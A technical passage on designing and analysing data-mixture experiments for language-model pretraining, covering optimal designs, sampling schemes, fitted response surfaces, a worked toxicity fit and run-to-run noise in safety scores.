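When the region has an irregular shape or the budget does not match any standard design, a computer can search for the best set of mixtures. The experimenter first chooses the function to fit. Let *f*(*x*) be the list of the function's terms for mixture *x*, such as (1, *p*, *p*²) for a quadratic in one share, *p*, and let *X* be the table whose rows are *f*(*x*) for each run.

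D-optimality chooses the runs that pin down the function's coefficients most tightly as a group. It does so by maximising

det(*X*ᵀ*X*)

I-optimality chooses the runs that give the most precise predictions on average over the region *R*. It minimises

(1 / volume of *R*) × ∫ *f*(*x*)ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*f*(*x*) d*x*

To fit a quadratic curve over toxic shares from 0% to 10% with 12 runs, a D-optimal design places four runs at each of 0%, 5% and 10%. An I-optimal design places three at each end and six at 5%, which lowers the average variance of the predictions by 11%.

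Goos, Jones and Syafitri (2016), in *I-Optimal Design of Mixture Experiments*, find it surprising that statisticians had mostly used D-optimality for mixtures, since the usual aim is to predict. They cite a 1975 result for quadratic functions of three ingredients, where the runs are divided among the three pure mixtures and the three 50:50 blends (the degree-2 lattice). Predictions are most precise when each blend gets more than twice as many runs as each pure mixture. With 30 runs, that means about seven per blend and three per pure mixture, while a D-optimal design would give each of the six mixtures five.

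The difference between the criteria matters more when one ingredient can vary only within a narrow range. Karl (2026), in *A Sphericity Filter for Space-Filling Designs in Noisy Experiments*, studied drug formulations in which one ingredient, a lipid called PEG, had to stay between 1% and 5%. In the standard mixture polynomial, the linear coefficient for PEG is the predicted result for pure PEG, which is far outside that range. Even in the I-optimal design, that coefficient's variance was about 100,000 times the variance of another lipid's coefficient. Minimising the summed variance of the coefficients therefore mostly meant improving predictions for blends that nobody would make. Across seven restricted regions, predictions from designs chosen this way had 1.3 to 3.4 times the average variance of predictions from I-optimal designs.

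Limiting the toxic share to between 0% and 10% creates the same problem, because the coefficient for toxic text describes a model trained entirely on it. I-optimality, which minimizes the average prediction variance across the region, is the better default for a map. The average can also give extra weight to part of the region, such as shares below 1%, if the developer is choosing among those shares.

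Both criteria assume that the experimenter has chosen the right function and, in their usual form, that the noise is independent between runs and equally large for every mixture. The D-optimal quadratic design above includes no mixtures between 0% and 5%, so it would miss a jump at 1%. Karl compared I-optimal designs with space-filling designs, which spread the runs evenly over the region, in simulations with two to four ordinary factors. The I-optimal designs had 23% less prediction error when the true response was quadratic and he fitted a quadratic, but 57% more when the response had a more complicated shape and he fitted a flexible function.

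This penalty shrank as the noise grew but did not disappear. With a quadratic fitted to the complicated responses, the I-optimal designs did better once the noise reached about 6% of the response's variation. When the test is noisy and there are few runs, this favours fitting a simple function and using a design suited to it, while a precise test makes even coverage more attractive.

Karl compromises by generating many space-filling designs and keeping one that also works well for fitting a simple function. In the drug example, this lowered the average prediction variance by about 24% compared with choosing for coverage alone, and made coverage only 2.3% worse. The selection happens before any training and adds almost no compute.

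### Random mixtures

Most work on data mixing for capability draws its mixtures at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of shares that sum to one. If the distribution is centred on the natural shares, domain *i* averages its natural share *π*ᵢ, and its standard deviation is

√(*π*ᵢ(1 − *π*ᵢ) / (*γ* + 1))

A large concentration *γ* keeps the mixtures close to the centre, while a small one gives sparse mixtures in which a few domains make up nearly all of the data. Liu and colleagues drew their RegMix mixtures with values of *γ* from 0.1 to 5 so that the trials would include extreme shares.

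This works badly for a rare domain at any concentration. If a domain's natural share is 1%, then with *γ* = 5 about 78% of draws give it less than 0.1% and 3% give it more than 10%, so fewer than one run in five falls in between. With *γ* = 500, about 95% of draws give it between 0.3% and 2%, and the experimenter learns nothing about higher doses.

Moving the centre of the sampling distribution towards an equal split helps by raising the shares of small domains. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) averages the natural shares with an equal split, because less valuable domains may hold more text. With equal weights and 24 domains, the centre for a domain with a natural share of 0.2% rises to about 2.2%. For a safety experiment, a more direct solution is to set the important domain's share in each mixture by hand and draw only the other shares at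 random.

LinMix replaces Dirichlet draws with pairs of extreme mixtures. Baniecki and colleagues put the domains in random order and give each one its maximum share until the shares add up to 100%. The next run uses the reverse order. With four domains that each have a maximum of 40%, one run might be (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0) and the next (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The two runs in each pair differ as much as possible, which makes it easier to separate the domains' effects.

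Training models only at zero and the maximum dose works well if the property changes linearly with dose, but it reveals little about the doses in between. In the 4chan study, for example, with only the 0% and 20% models, toxicity after DPO would have seemed to fall steadily as the share of 4chan data rose, when it actually increased from 15% to 20%.

### Olmix on the number and placement of runs

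The most systematic tests of these choices come from Olmix, the framework that Chen and colleagues developed for pretraining Olmo 3. In their main experiments, they divided web text into 24 topics and trained 30-million-parameter proxy models on 3 billion tokens each. They scored each model by its bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks in maths, code and question answering. They checked the method's mixtures by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

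To find out how many runs the method needs, they tried it with 6, 12, 18 and 24 topics. Their function needs at least one more run than there are domains, so they tested one to five times that minimum. The error depended on the multiple and hardly at all on the number of domains. It was close to zero from three times the minimum upwards, which gives a rule of at least

3 × (number of domains + 1)

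or 75 runs for 24 domains. Some earlier work had assumed that the number of runs must grow with the square of the number of domains.

They also compared sparse and dense draws. In the sparse sets, they changed every share below 5% to zero and rescaled the rest. In the dense sets, they discarded any mixture that left a domain out. Sparse draws worked better for topics, and dense draws worked better for whole sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and code. They suspect that the best mixture of topics leaves out some, such as adult content, whereas developers pick each source because it is useful.

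A safety experiment should not copy the sparse recipe unchanged, because the recipe removes every dose between 0% and 5%, the range where a rare domain needs the most runs.

The third test moved the centre of the draws. The table shows the larger model's average bits per byte (lower is better) after training on the proposed mixture, and the correlation between predicted and measured scores on held-out mixtures.

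| Centre of the draws | Bits per byte | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 0.765 | 0.748 |
| A mixture already predicted to be good | 0.763 | 0.835 |
| A mixture predicted to be bad | 0.797 | 0.661 |

A badly placed centre hurts a search for the best mixture. The test was severe, though, because the researchers chose the bad centre to have the worst possible predicted score. They also drew the held-out mixtures from around the best ones, so the correlations measure how well each set of runs predicts the scores of good mixtures. A map also needs accurate predictions around bad mixtures, so some runs should use mixtures from that region.

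### Why 75 runs may not be enough for a map

The rule of three runs per domain may not hold for safety. Chen and colleagues defined error as the gap between the proposed mixture's score and the best score in the same set of trials. By that definition, a function can have low error if it leads to a good mixture, even if it mispredicts the scores of most other mixtures.

Their function also has only one coefficient per domain for each task, plus a constant. A map that allows the effect of toxic text to depend on the other domains needs more coefficients. The table shows the number of coefficients in an ordinary polynomial.

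| Terms in the function | 4 domains | 24 domains |
|---|---|---|
| One per domain | 4 | 24 |
| Also toxic text's interaction with each other domain | 7 | 47 |
| All pairwise interactions | 10 | 300 |

With 24 domains, 75 runs can't determine 300 coefficients. If three runs per coefficient were still enough, the middle row would need 141 runs and the bottom row 900. Nobody has tested that ratio for safety outcomes, which may need more runs per coefficient because they are noisier than an average of bits per byte over 52 tasks.

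Merging domains is usually the better solution. With four domains, such as toxic text, other forum text, code and everything else, the full set of interactions needs 10 coefficients, so 30 runs would give three runs per coefficient. Merging loses detail about the merged domains, but that detail rarely matters when the study is about one kind of text.

### Choosing mixtures one at a time

All these designs fix the mixtures before training starts. Bayesian optimisation chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, repeat four steps:

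1. Fit a Gaussian process, a flexible function that gives each mixture a predicted score and an uncertainty.
2. Find the mixture with the highest value on a rule that balances good predictions against uncertainty.
3. Train a model on that mixture and measure it.
4. Add the result and start again.

Their standard rule is expected improvement. When higher scores are better and *y*\* is the best score so far, the value of a candidate mixture is the average of max(0, *y* − *y*\*) over its possible scores *y*.

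Tests of the method used archived results, so the score of each chosen mixture could be looked up without training a new model. On RegMix's runs, the method needed 24 units of compute to find the best archived mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 45 for the best earlier method. A version that also chose the size of each trial model needed 7.7 units.

*Data Mixture Optimization*, a related 2025 project, also chooses the number of training steps. It includes a simulator built from 472 pretraining runs, so researchers can test a selection rule without training any models.

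Mapping the misalignment rate across mixtures requires a different rule from searching for the lowest rate. Suppose the lowest rate so far is 9%. The function predicts 10% for mixture A, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 45% for mixture B, with a standard deviation of 8. Expected improvement is about 0.4 points for A and practically zero for B, so an experimenter seeking the lowest rate would train A. One who wants a map should train B, because its prediction is much less certain.

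It is better to train the mixture that most reduces the average uncertainty over the whole region, which is I-optimality applied one run at a time, than to always train the most uncertain mixture, because uncertainty is usually greatest at the edges of the region. If the developer cares about a particular limit, such as a misalignment rate of 20%, they can instead favour mixtures whose rate might be above or below it.

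Choosing runs one at a time also helps less with mapping how the outcome varies across mixtures than with searching for the best mixture. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the uncertainty depends on which mixtures the experimenter has trained but not on their scores, so the experimenter could plan all the runs in advance. The scores help only by improving the estimates of the settings, such as how quickly the outcome changes with the mixture and how noisy it is. Two or three batches capture much of that benefit and let the runs within each batch train in parallel.

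One of those settings needs care when a domain is rare. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues measure the similarity of two mixtures *p* and *p*′ as

exp(−‖*p* − *p*′‖² / 2*σ*²)

with the same length scale *σ* for every domain. If *σ* is 0.2, replacing 1% of the web text with toxic text gives a similarity of 0.998, while moving 20% from web to code gives 0.37. The function therefore treats 0% and 1% toxic text as almost the same mixture, even if the model's behaviour changes sharply between them. Giving the toxic domain its own length scale, or measuring its share on a roughly logarithmic scale, avoids this.

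The choice of score also matters. In another archive of models, fine-tuned on different mixtures, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues found that the mixture with the best average result was among the worst on one coding test. They suggest that researchers who care about particular tests, such as safety tests, may need a more robust measure than a simple average. In a safety experiment, it is safer to fit a separate function to each outcome and choose new mixtures that reduce the uncertainty in all of them.

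## What surface should be fitted to the results?

After training and testing the models, the experimenter fits a response surface, a function that predicts the outcome for every mixture, including untested ones. The function that has worked best for capability scores can't represent an outcome that is best at an intermediate share of one kind of data, which is the pattern Li and colleagues reported for toxic text. A safety experiment may therefore need a different function.

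### Why ordinary regression fails

Ordinary linear regression predicts an outcome as a constant plus a coefficient times each input. When the inputs are shares, the constant is redundant because the shares always sum to one. For example, 20 × web + 2 × code + 60 × forum gives the same toxicity predictions as 2 + 18 × web + 0 × code + 58 × forum. Infinitely many other sets of coefficients fit equally well, so least squares has no unique solution.

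Some published fits include the constant anyway. *MixAtlas* (2026), a method for choosing midtraining data for multimodal models, includes one in a quadratic and interprets each domain's coefficient as that domain's marginal contribution. Software can still estimate the coefficients, for instance by penalising large ones, as Liu and colleagues did for RegMix's linear fit, but the estimates then depend partly on the penalty.

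A quadratic has more redundancy. Its usual form is

*y* = *a*₀ + Σ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *a*ᵢᵢ*x*ᵢ² + Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

where the last sum runs over pairs of different domains. The constant *a*₀ equals *a*₀ × Σ *x*ᵢ, so it can merge with the linear terms. The squares can go too, because the other shares sum to 1 − *x*ᵢ:

*x*ᵢ² = *x*ᵢ(1 − Σ *x*ⱼ) = *x*ᵢ − Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ  (summing over *j* ≠ *i*)

Substituting both gives Scheffé's quadratic,

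*y* = Σ βᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

with βᵢ = *a*₀ + *a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢᵢ and βᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ − *a*ᵢᵢ − *a*ⱼⱼ. For three domains, this reduces ten coefficients to six without changing any prediction.

Each βᵢ is the predicted outcome for a model trained only on domain *i*. Each βᵢⱼ measures how far a blend of two domains differs from the weighted average of the two pure results. In NIST's yarn example, the fitted stretch is 11.7 for pure polyethylene and 9.4 for pure polystyrene, and the interaction coefficient is 19.0. The two pure results average 10.55, and the interaction adds 19.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.75, so the predicted stretch of a 50:50 blend is 15.3.

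*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) fitted this function, which has 153 terms for 17 domains, to the results from RegMix's 512 small models. The interactions improved the fit by far more than chance would explain, and a penalty that shrinks weak coefficients to zero left 80 terms. On 256 mixtures not used in the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the linear terms alone.

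The four strongest interactions all paired web text with a specialised domain, such as scientific papers or code, and all lowered the loss. Mao and Du conclude that web text and these domains complement each other, but diminishing returns from web text could explain much of the pattern more simply. RegMix's outcome was the loss on web text, which probably falls quickly with the first web tokens and more slowly after that. Scheffé's form has no squared terms, so it can only express this curvature through interactions. If the true function contained 2 × web², the fit would show an interaction of −2 between web text and every other domain, even if none of them helped. The measured values for the strongest pairs are similar, from −2.62 to −1.78.

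### Functions designed for language models

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a function with fewer coefficients. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of code and web text. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on either domain, the logarithm of what remained was a straight line in that domain's share. With more domains this becomes the log-linear law,

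*L* = *c* + exp(*A*₁*p*₁ + … + *A*ₘ*p*ₘ)

where *c* is the loss that no change of mixture can remove. Suppose that for loss on code, *c* is 0.8 and the coefficients are 0.5 for web text and −2.5 for code. The predicted loss is 2.45 with no code, 2.02 with 10%, 1.17 with 50% and 1.07 with 60%. The first ten points of code lower the loss by 0.43, while the step from 50% to 60% lowers it by only 0.10.

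Ye and colleagues chose this form from four candidates by fitting each to 24 mixtures of three domains and using the fits to predict the results of eight others. For code, the average error was 0.037, compared with 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the range. A candidate with two more coefficients did about as well. *Aioli* (2024) independently checked the law on six sets of data and found that it explained an average of 99% of the variation in loss.

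Their version also multiplies the exponential by a constant *k*, which is redundant for the same reason as the constant in ordinary regression. Adding ln *k* to every coefficient has the same effect as multiplying the exponential by *k*. Only the differences between coefficients have a definite meaning, because the sign of each coefficient depends on the choice of *k*. A negative coefficient therefore doesn't show that a domain helps, though they read it that way.

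Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, used a power law instead. The loss on domain *i* depends on its own share *r*ᵢ and the number of training steps *s*:

*L*ᵢ = (*A*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ^αᵢ) × (*B*ᵢ / *s*^βᵢ + *C*ᵢ)

If αᵢ is 0.1, each doubling of the share cuts the loss by about 7%, whatever the starting share. The law has only five coefficients per domain, however many other domains there are. However, the predicted loss goes to infinity as the share approaches zero, but real models have a finite loss on text they weren't trained on. This rules out the plain power law for most safety experiments, which nearly always include a model trained without the domain being studied. AutoScale, a related law, avoids the problem by adding a constant to each share.

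RegMix's main function was a set of decision trees. A tree splits the mixtures into groups by tests such as whether the web share is above 30%, and predicts one value for each group. The software, LightGBM, builds many small trees, each correcting the errors left by the trees before it. Researchers don't have to choose an equation, and trees can represent sudden jumps in the results. However, the fitted surface is made of flat steps, it stays flat beyond the outermost mixtures, and placing the steps well takes many runs.

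A Gaussian process, which Bayesian optimisation also uses, predicts a mixture's outcome from its similarity to the mixtures already trained. Suppose the average outcome is 31, outcomes vary across mixtures with a standard deviation of 6, and the only run so far scored 27 with a measurement noise of 2. For a mixture with a similarity of 0.9 to that run, the prediction is 27.8 with a standard deviation of 3.1. At a similarity of 0.2, the prediction is 30.3, close to the average, and the standard deviation rises to 5.9. If the similarity rule suits the outcome, a large standard deviation shows which predictions are still mostly guesswork.

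### Which function predicts best

The best function to fit depends on the number of runs. Chen and colleagues compared the functions on their 24 topics of web text, fitting each to between 25 and 118 runs and testing it on ten other mixtures. A version of BiMix predicted best with 25 runs. From 75 runs onwards, the log-linear law was consistently best, and the correlation between its predictions and the measured scores reached about 0.80 at 118 runs. LightGBM needed more than 118 runs for an adequate fit. When they used 128 runs to choose a mixture for a larger model, the log-linear law again gave the best result.

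Ten test mixtures are too few to separate functions that perform similarly, but the effect of the number of runs helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. With 512 runs, RegMix's trees reached a rank correlation of 0.98 on new mixtures, compared with 0.90 for a linear function.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether to fit one function to the average score or a separate one to each of the 52 tasks and then average the predictions:

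| One function for | Correlation on held-out mixtures | Larger model's bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | 0.983 | 0.765 |
| Each family of tasks (maths, code, question answering) | 0.958 | 0.777 |
| The overall average | 0.866 | 0.774 |

Fitting a separate function to each task works better than fitting one function to the average across tasks, even though the data for each task is noisier. This is probably because tasks respond to the mixture in different ways. An average of exponentials with different coefficients is not itself an exponential. The same reasoning supports fitting each safety outcome separately.

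Dai and Zheng found a different ranking on 64 of RegMix's 1-billion-parameter models. On held-out mixtures, the log-linear law's predictions of loss on the training domains were off by 7.0% on average, compared with 6.5% for trees and 3.0% for BiMix. But the log-linear law's absolute error was less than half of BiMix's (0.059 against 0.144), so even in this one test the ranking depends on whether the experimenter measures relative or absolute error.

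Their own function had the lowest error on both measures (1.5% and 0.034). It comes from a theory of why loss responds to the mixture as it does. They assume that all domains share common skills, such as grammar, and that each also has a long list of rarer skills of its own. A model has room for only some of these, so it learns the ones that reduce its training loss most. The loss on domain *i* is then approximately

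*L*ᵢ ≈ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ^(−*b*ᵢ) + *A*ᵢ(*Dh*ᵢ)^(−*a*ᵢ) + *E*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is how far down domain *i*'s list of skills the model gets, *h*ᵢ is the domain's share, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*ᵢ is the loss that always remains. The first term is the loss from skills the model never learned, and it depends on every domain's share because the domains share the model's limited capacity. The second is the error in skills it learned from too few examples.

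If two domains differ only in their shares, *b* = 1, and we ignore the shared skills, each domain gets room in proportion to the square root of its share. A domain with a 10% share gets 25% of the room. Doubling its share to 20% raises this to 33%, which lowers its own first term by a quarter and raises the other domain's by an eighth.

This helps explain why exponentials and power laws both fit loss well. As text from a domain is added, the loss on that domain falls by less and less, and both curves have that shape. But the theory covers only loss on the training domains, so it gives no reason to expect the toxicity of a post-trained model to follow the same kind of curve. Dai and Zheng leave downstream tasks to future work.

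### Representing a best share in the middle

The log-linear law has a property that matters for safety. Take any two mixtures, *u* and *v*, and move from one to the other in a straight line, so that the mixture at step *t* is *u* + *t*(*v* − *u*). The exponent is then

*A* · *u* + *t* × *A* · (*v* − *u*)

which is linear in *t*. An exponential of a linear function only rises or only falls, or stays level if the slope is zero. A single log-linear function therefore can't show toxicity falling as the toxic share goes from 0% to 10% and rising again by 20%. It will always put the best share at one end of the range.

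A useful law must allow a minimum in the middle, since otherwise the best training set would consist of a single domain. Ye and colleagues allow for one by adding several log-linear functions together. Loss on a mixed test set, for example, combines a curve for code that falls as the code share rises with a curve for prose that rises. When the makeup of the test set is unknown, they assume hidden domains, usually 30, and estimate their weights as part of the fit. This is practical for loss but requires too many coefficients for a small safety experiment. Even two exponentials in one share need five coefficients, and the 4chan study's fine-tuning results cover only five shares.

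| Function | Coefficients for *m* domains | Best share in the middle? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheffé linear | *m* | No | Ignores curvature |
| Scheffé quadratic | *m*(*m* + 1)/2 | Yes | Smooths over sudden changes |
| Log-linear | *m* + 1 | No | Can only rise or fall along a line |
| Decision trees | Grows with the data | Yes | Needs hundreds of runs |
| Gaussian process | A few settings | Yes | Depends on the similarity rule |

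A quadratic is a sensible default for a dozen runs and one or two important domains, with a Gaussian process as a check on its shape. If there are many domains and too few runs for a full quadratic, the experimenter can allow curvature only for the domain that matters and use linear terms for the rest.

### A worked fit to the toxicity scores

Li and colleagues' ToxiGen scores after DPO, listed again in the table below, are a good example. The arithmetic is easier with *u* = (share − 10)/5, which turns the five toxic shares into −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

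1. The average score is 31.288.
2. The linear coefficient is Σ*uy* / Σ*u*² = −26.07 / 10 = −2.607.
3. The quadratic coefficient is Σ(*u*² − 2)*y* / Σ(*u*² − 2)² = 20.71 / 14 = 1.479.
4. The fitted curve is *ŷ* = 31.288 − 2.607*u* + 1.479(*u*² − 2). With *x* as the share in per cent, this is *ŷ* = 39.46 − 1.705*x* + 0.0592*x*².
5. The curve is lowest where its slope is zero, at *u* = 2.607 / (2 × 1.479) = 0.881, which is a share of 14.4%.

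| Toxic share | Measured | Fitted | Residual | Predicted from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.86 | 39.46 | −0.60 | 44.11 |
| 5% | 33.91 | 32.42 | +1.49 | 31.53 |
| 10% | 27.45 | 28.33 | −0.88 | 29.16 |
| 15% | 26.88 | 27.20 | −0.32 | 27.39 |
| 20% | 29.34 | 29.03 | +0.31 | 26.65 |

The squared residuals sum to 3.565. Five results minus three coefficients leave two degrees of freedom, so the residual standard deviation *s* is √(3.565 / 2) = 1.34. The standard error of the minimum, in units of *u*, is approximately

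(*s* / (2 × 1.479)) × √(1/10 + 4 × 0.881² / 14) = 0.256

or 1.28 percentage points. With two degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors each way, far more than the usual 1.96. The result is 14.4% plus or minus 5.5 points, or about 9% to 20%.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes a precise estimate of the curvature. The quadratic coefficient is 4.15 times its standard error, just short of the 4.30 needed for significance at the 5% level (*p* ≈ 0.054). Fieller's method, which includes every share at which the slope could plausibly be zero, gives an interval that starts near 11% and has no upper limit. The ToxiGen scores therefore don't rule out a curve that keeps falling beyond 20%.

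They don't establish a rise either. A curve that passes through the first two scores and then stays flat at 27.9 from 10% onwards has a sum of squared residuals of 3.3, slightly less than the quadratic's. The best log-linear curve has as many coefficients as the quadratic but fits much worse, with a sum of 11.0, mainly because it falls too slowly before 10%.

The RealToxicityPrompts scores for the same models support a minimum more clearly. The same steps give a minimum at 13.7%, with a Fieller interval of about 12% to 16%, and the flat alternative fits five times worse than the quadratic. Any quirk of the trained models affects both tests, so this result isn't independent confirmation. The interval also assumes that the true curve is quadratic and depends on a noise estimate from two degrees of freedom.

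Anyone quoting a best share from these results should give a range and name the intervention, because toxicity under steering was lowest at 10%. The exact share matters little over much of the range. The fitted ToxiGen score at 10% is only 1.1 points above the minimum, so a developer with other reasons to use less toxic text would lose little by choosing 10% over 14%.

Results above 20% toxic text would help most. Li and colleagues trained models with 25% but report DPO results only up to 20%. At 25%, the quadratic predicts a score of 33.8 and the flat curve predicts 27.9, so running DPO on those models would help decide between the two curves without new pretraining.

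The fit also shows why the coefficients for pure domains need careful interpretation. In Scheffé's form, each of these coefficients is the curve's predicted score for a model trained only on that domain. The coefficient for clean text is 39, close to the clean model's measured score. The coefficient for 4chan text is 461, on a scale that stops at 100. That prediction extrapolates to five times the largest 4chan share in the fit.

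### Rates and thresholds

Many safety outcomes are rates, which can't go below 0% or above 100%, but a straight line or a quadratic can. In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding about 1% of documents on well-behaved AI lowered the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 9%. A straight line through those two points predicts −27% at a share of 2%. Fitting the log-odds instead avoids this:

logit(*r*) = ln(*r* / (1 − *r*))

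The two rates become −0.20 and −2.31. The line reaches −4.43 at a share of 2%, which converts back to a rate of 1.2%. That rate is possible, but two points aren't enough to tell whether it is right.

If a model gives no misaligned answers in 200 questions, its log-odds are minus infinity. Logistic regression handles this case because it works with the counts directly, but its standard errors are too small unless the experimenter also allows for variation between training runs. The log-odds transform matters most near 0% and 100%. On the DPO scores, which lie between 27 and 39 out of 100, it leaves the minimum at 14.4%.

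A threshold is harder to fit. Suppose the misalignment rate is 40% at shares of 0% and 1%, and 10% at 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A quadratic fitted to these six points predicts 29% at a share of 1%, which is 11 points too low. It also predicts that the rate is lowest at a share of about 4% and then rises slightly, when the true rate is flat from 2% onwards. Mao and Du warn that a quadratic may be too restrictive when thresholds dominate.

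Plotting the raw results beside the curve will usually reveal such a failure. If the results seem to jump, the experimenter can fit them with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the share, using the zero-share model's result as the starting level, then train another model or two near the jump. A smooth Gaussian process with too long a length scale has the same weakness as a quadratic.

### Checking on held-out mixtures

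A function with enough coefficients will fit its own data well even if it can't predict new results. The last column of the toxicity table gives a fairer test, because each prediction comes from a quadratic fitted to the other four scores. The average error is 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary residuals. At 20% toxic text, the residual is 0.3, but a curve fitted without that result predicts 26.65, which is below the measured score at 15%, and so misses the rise.

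The quadratic still predicts better than the average of the other four scores, which would be off by 5.1 points. Studies should report a simple baseline like this beside every error, as Ye and colleagues do in their comparison.

Leaving out one result at a time requires no extra training runs, but it is a harsh test at the ends of the range, where the curve has to extrapolate. If the budget allows, it is better to train two or three extra mixtures in the region the developer will choose from and keep them out of the fit. If the experimenter uses these mixtures to pick between functions, the chosen function's error on them will look slightly too low, so the final error should be measured on mixtures that weren't used to make that choice.

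The surface's prediction error should be measured in the units of the outcome. Correlation suits a search, which only has to rank mixtures, but not a map, which has to predict the outcome's actual value. If the true misalignment rates are 5%, 10% and 20% and the predictions are 20%, 25% and 35%, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is 15 points too high. Accuracy on held-out mixtures also doesn't measure how well the surface predicts results for different models or data. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a fitted function is not guaranteed to hold outside the conditions that produced it.

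### Reading causes into coefficients

Comparing the outcomes of two mixtures gives evidence about cause, but a single coefficient doesn't. In Mao and Du's fit, the Enron emails, a small archive of corporate correspondence, had the lowest linear coefficient for loss. RegMix's random draws rarely gave such a small domain a large share, so the coefficient describes a model trained on a mixture far from nearly all those in the experiment. Taken literally, it would make office email the best single source for predicting web text, but Mao and Du warn against reading these coefficients as the results of training on one domain.

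Overlap between domains can also make coefficients misleading. Suppose a model gets better at recognising abuse as abusive text rises to 2% of its training data, and gains nothing after that. Adding abusive forum posts then helps if the web text is clean, but has no effect if the web text already contains 2% abuse. In the second case, a reader could wrongly conclude from the forum coefficient that abusive text is useless. Both results would be correct for their own mixtures, but the labels "web" and "forum" don't show how much abusive text each domain contains. Measuring that share in every domain, and fitting the outcome to the total share as well as the domain proportions, would reveal the overlap.

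Interactions are just as easy to over-interpret. Mao and Du found a few pairs of domains that raised the loss more than their separate effects would predict. They suggest that the domains in each pair supply overlapping information or compete, but one of the strongest pairs is medical grant records and computer code, which have little obvious overlap.

It is safer to report the predicted effect of a specific swap, such as 5% forum text in place of web text, with its uncertainty. That prediction doesn't depend on how the fitted function is parameterized, and another researcher can check it by training one model with the swap and one without.

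## How many repeat runs are needed?

The number of repeat runs needed depends on how much scores vary between runs of the same mixture. If the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference between two mixtures takes about six runs of each, but most safety studies have trained one or two.

### Sources of noise

Two models trained on the same mixture can score differently for at least seven reasons.

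| Source of noise | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Pretrain again |
| Order of the training data | Pretrain again |
| Which documents represent each domain | Pretrain again on a fresh draw |
| Post-training seed | Repeat post-training on the same base model |
| Random choices while writing answers | Sample more answers |
| Prompt wording | Test more wordings |
| The finite set of test questions | Write more questions |

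Measuring the first three requires a new pretraining run. More questions or sampled answers make one model's score more precise, but they don't measure how another model trained on the same mixture would score. Changing the seed doesn't change which documents are used unless the experimenter also draws a new sample from each domain.

Fixing the seed doesn't make a run repeatable. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues started several runs of a 1-billion-parameter model with the same seed, code and data. The weights already differed after the first step, because GPU computations are not exactly repeatable. By the end of two full runs, their weights were about 94% as far apart as those of models trained with different seeds.

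### What published error bars cover

In a mixture experiment, the unit of replication is the training run, because the experimenter assigns a mixture to a whole run. Results from different prompts, answers or parts of one model are repeated measurements of the same run. Counting them as independent repeats makes a result look more certain than it is.

Li and colleagues replicated training in the 4chan experiment, using two seeds per mixture. Two runs give a very imprecise estimate of the noise, since a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. Pooling the pairs from all six mixtures narrows this to between 0.64 and 2.2 times, if the noise is similar across mixtures. Other researchers can only pool runs this way if a study publishes the score of every run.

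Their probe test instead treats attention heads as the unit. It found that probes were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one (*p* = 0.0002). Each model has 384 heads, but they all come from one training run, so the test shows that these two models differ without showing that the 4chan text caused the difference. Suppose that retraining on the same mixture shifts a model's average probe accuracy by about 1 point. Two models trained on the same mixture would then typically differ by 1.4 points, which is more than the observed gap of about 0.9, and the test could still give a tiny *p*-value.

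Tice and colleagues trained each model once, and their error bars cover only variation across eight prompts. These error bars can show that one particular model picks the misaligned option more often than another, but not that a second pair of runs would differ in the same way.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports error bands over "5 seeds", which are almost certainly decoding seeds rather than separate pretraining runs. The bands appear only for ordinary sampling, but five pretraining runs would also have given different results under the deterministic decoding method. The appendix also describes averaging over five samples. One caption for the probe results mentions five training runs, but the methods section describes five fits of the classifier.

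Sam and colleagues found the safest models at the middle starting points. If timing had no real effect, noise alone would put the safest of the four models at one of the two middle points half the time. Testing the same four models again after fine-tuning only weakly confirms the result, because any quirk of a pretraining run can carry over.

### How much scores vary between runs

Few studies have measured the spread of a safety score across pretraining runs. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured it for social bias in the ten 410-million-parameter models from the PolyPythias collection. Their tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. Chang and colleagues measured how often models failed to refuse. They took models that another project had pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three seeds per recipe,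 and gave each model the same safety training twice, using a different seed each time.

| Outcome | Model size | Pretraining runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias on CrowS-Pairs | 410 million | 10 | 1.2 points |
| Bias on StereoSet | 410 million | 10 | 0.8 points |
| Non-refusal of jailbreak prompts | 1 billion | 3 for each of 25 recipes | 2.7 points |
| Non-refusal of harmless prompts | 1 billion | 3 for each of 25 recipes | 4.1 points |

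The last two rows exclude noise from post-training. None of these studies measured the spread for generated toxicity, steerability or the misalignment rate, so an experimenter studying those has to run a pilot or borrow an estimate.

Models can also differ more in one category than in their overall scores. On CrowS-Pairs, the ten models' overall scores spanned 3.9 points, but their scores for bias about physical appearance spanned 19.4 points. A claim about one category of harm may therefore need many more runs, or more questions, than a claim about the average.

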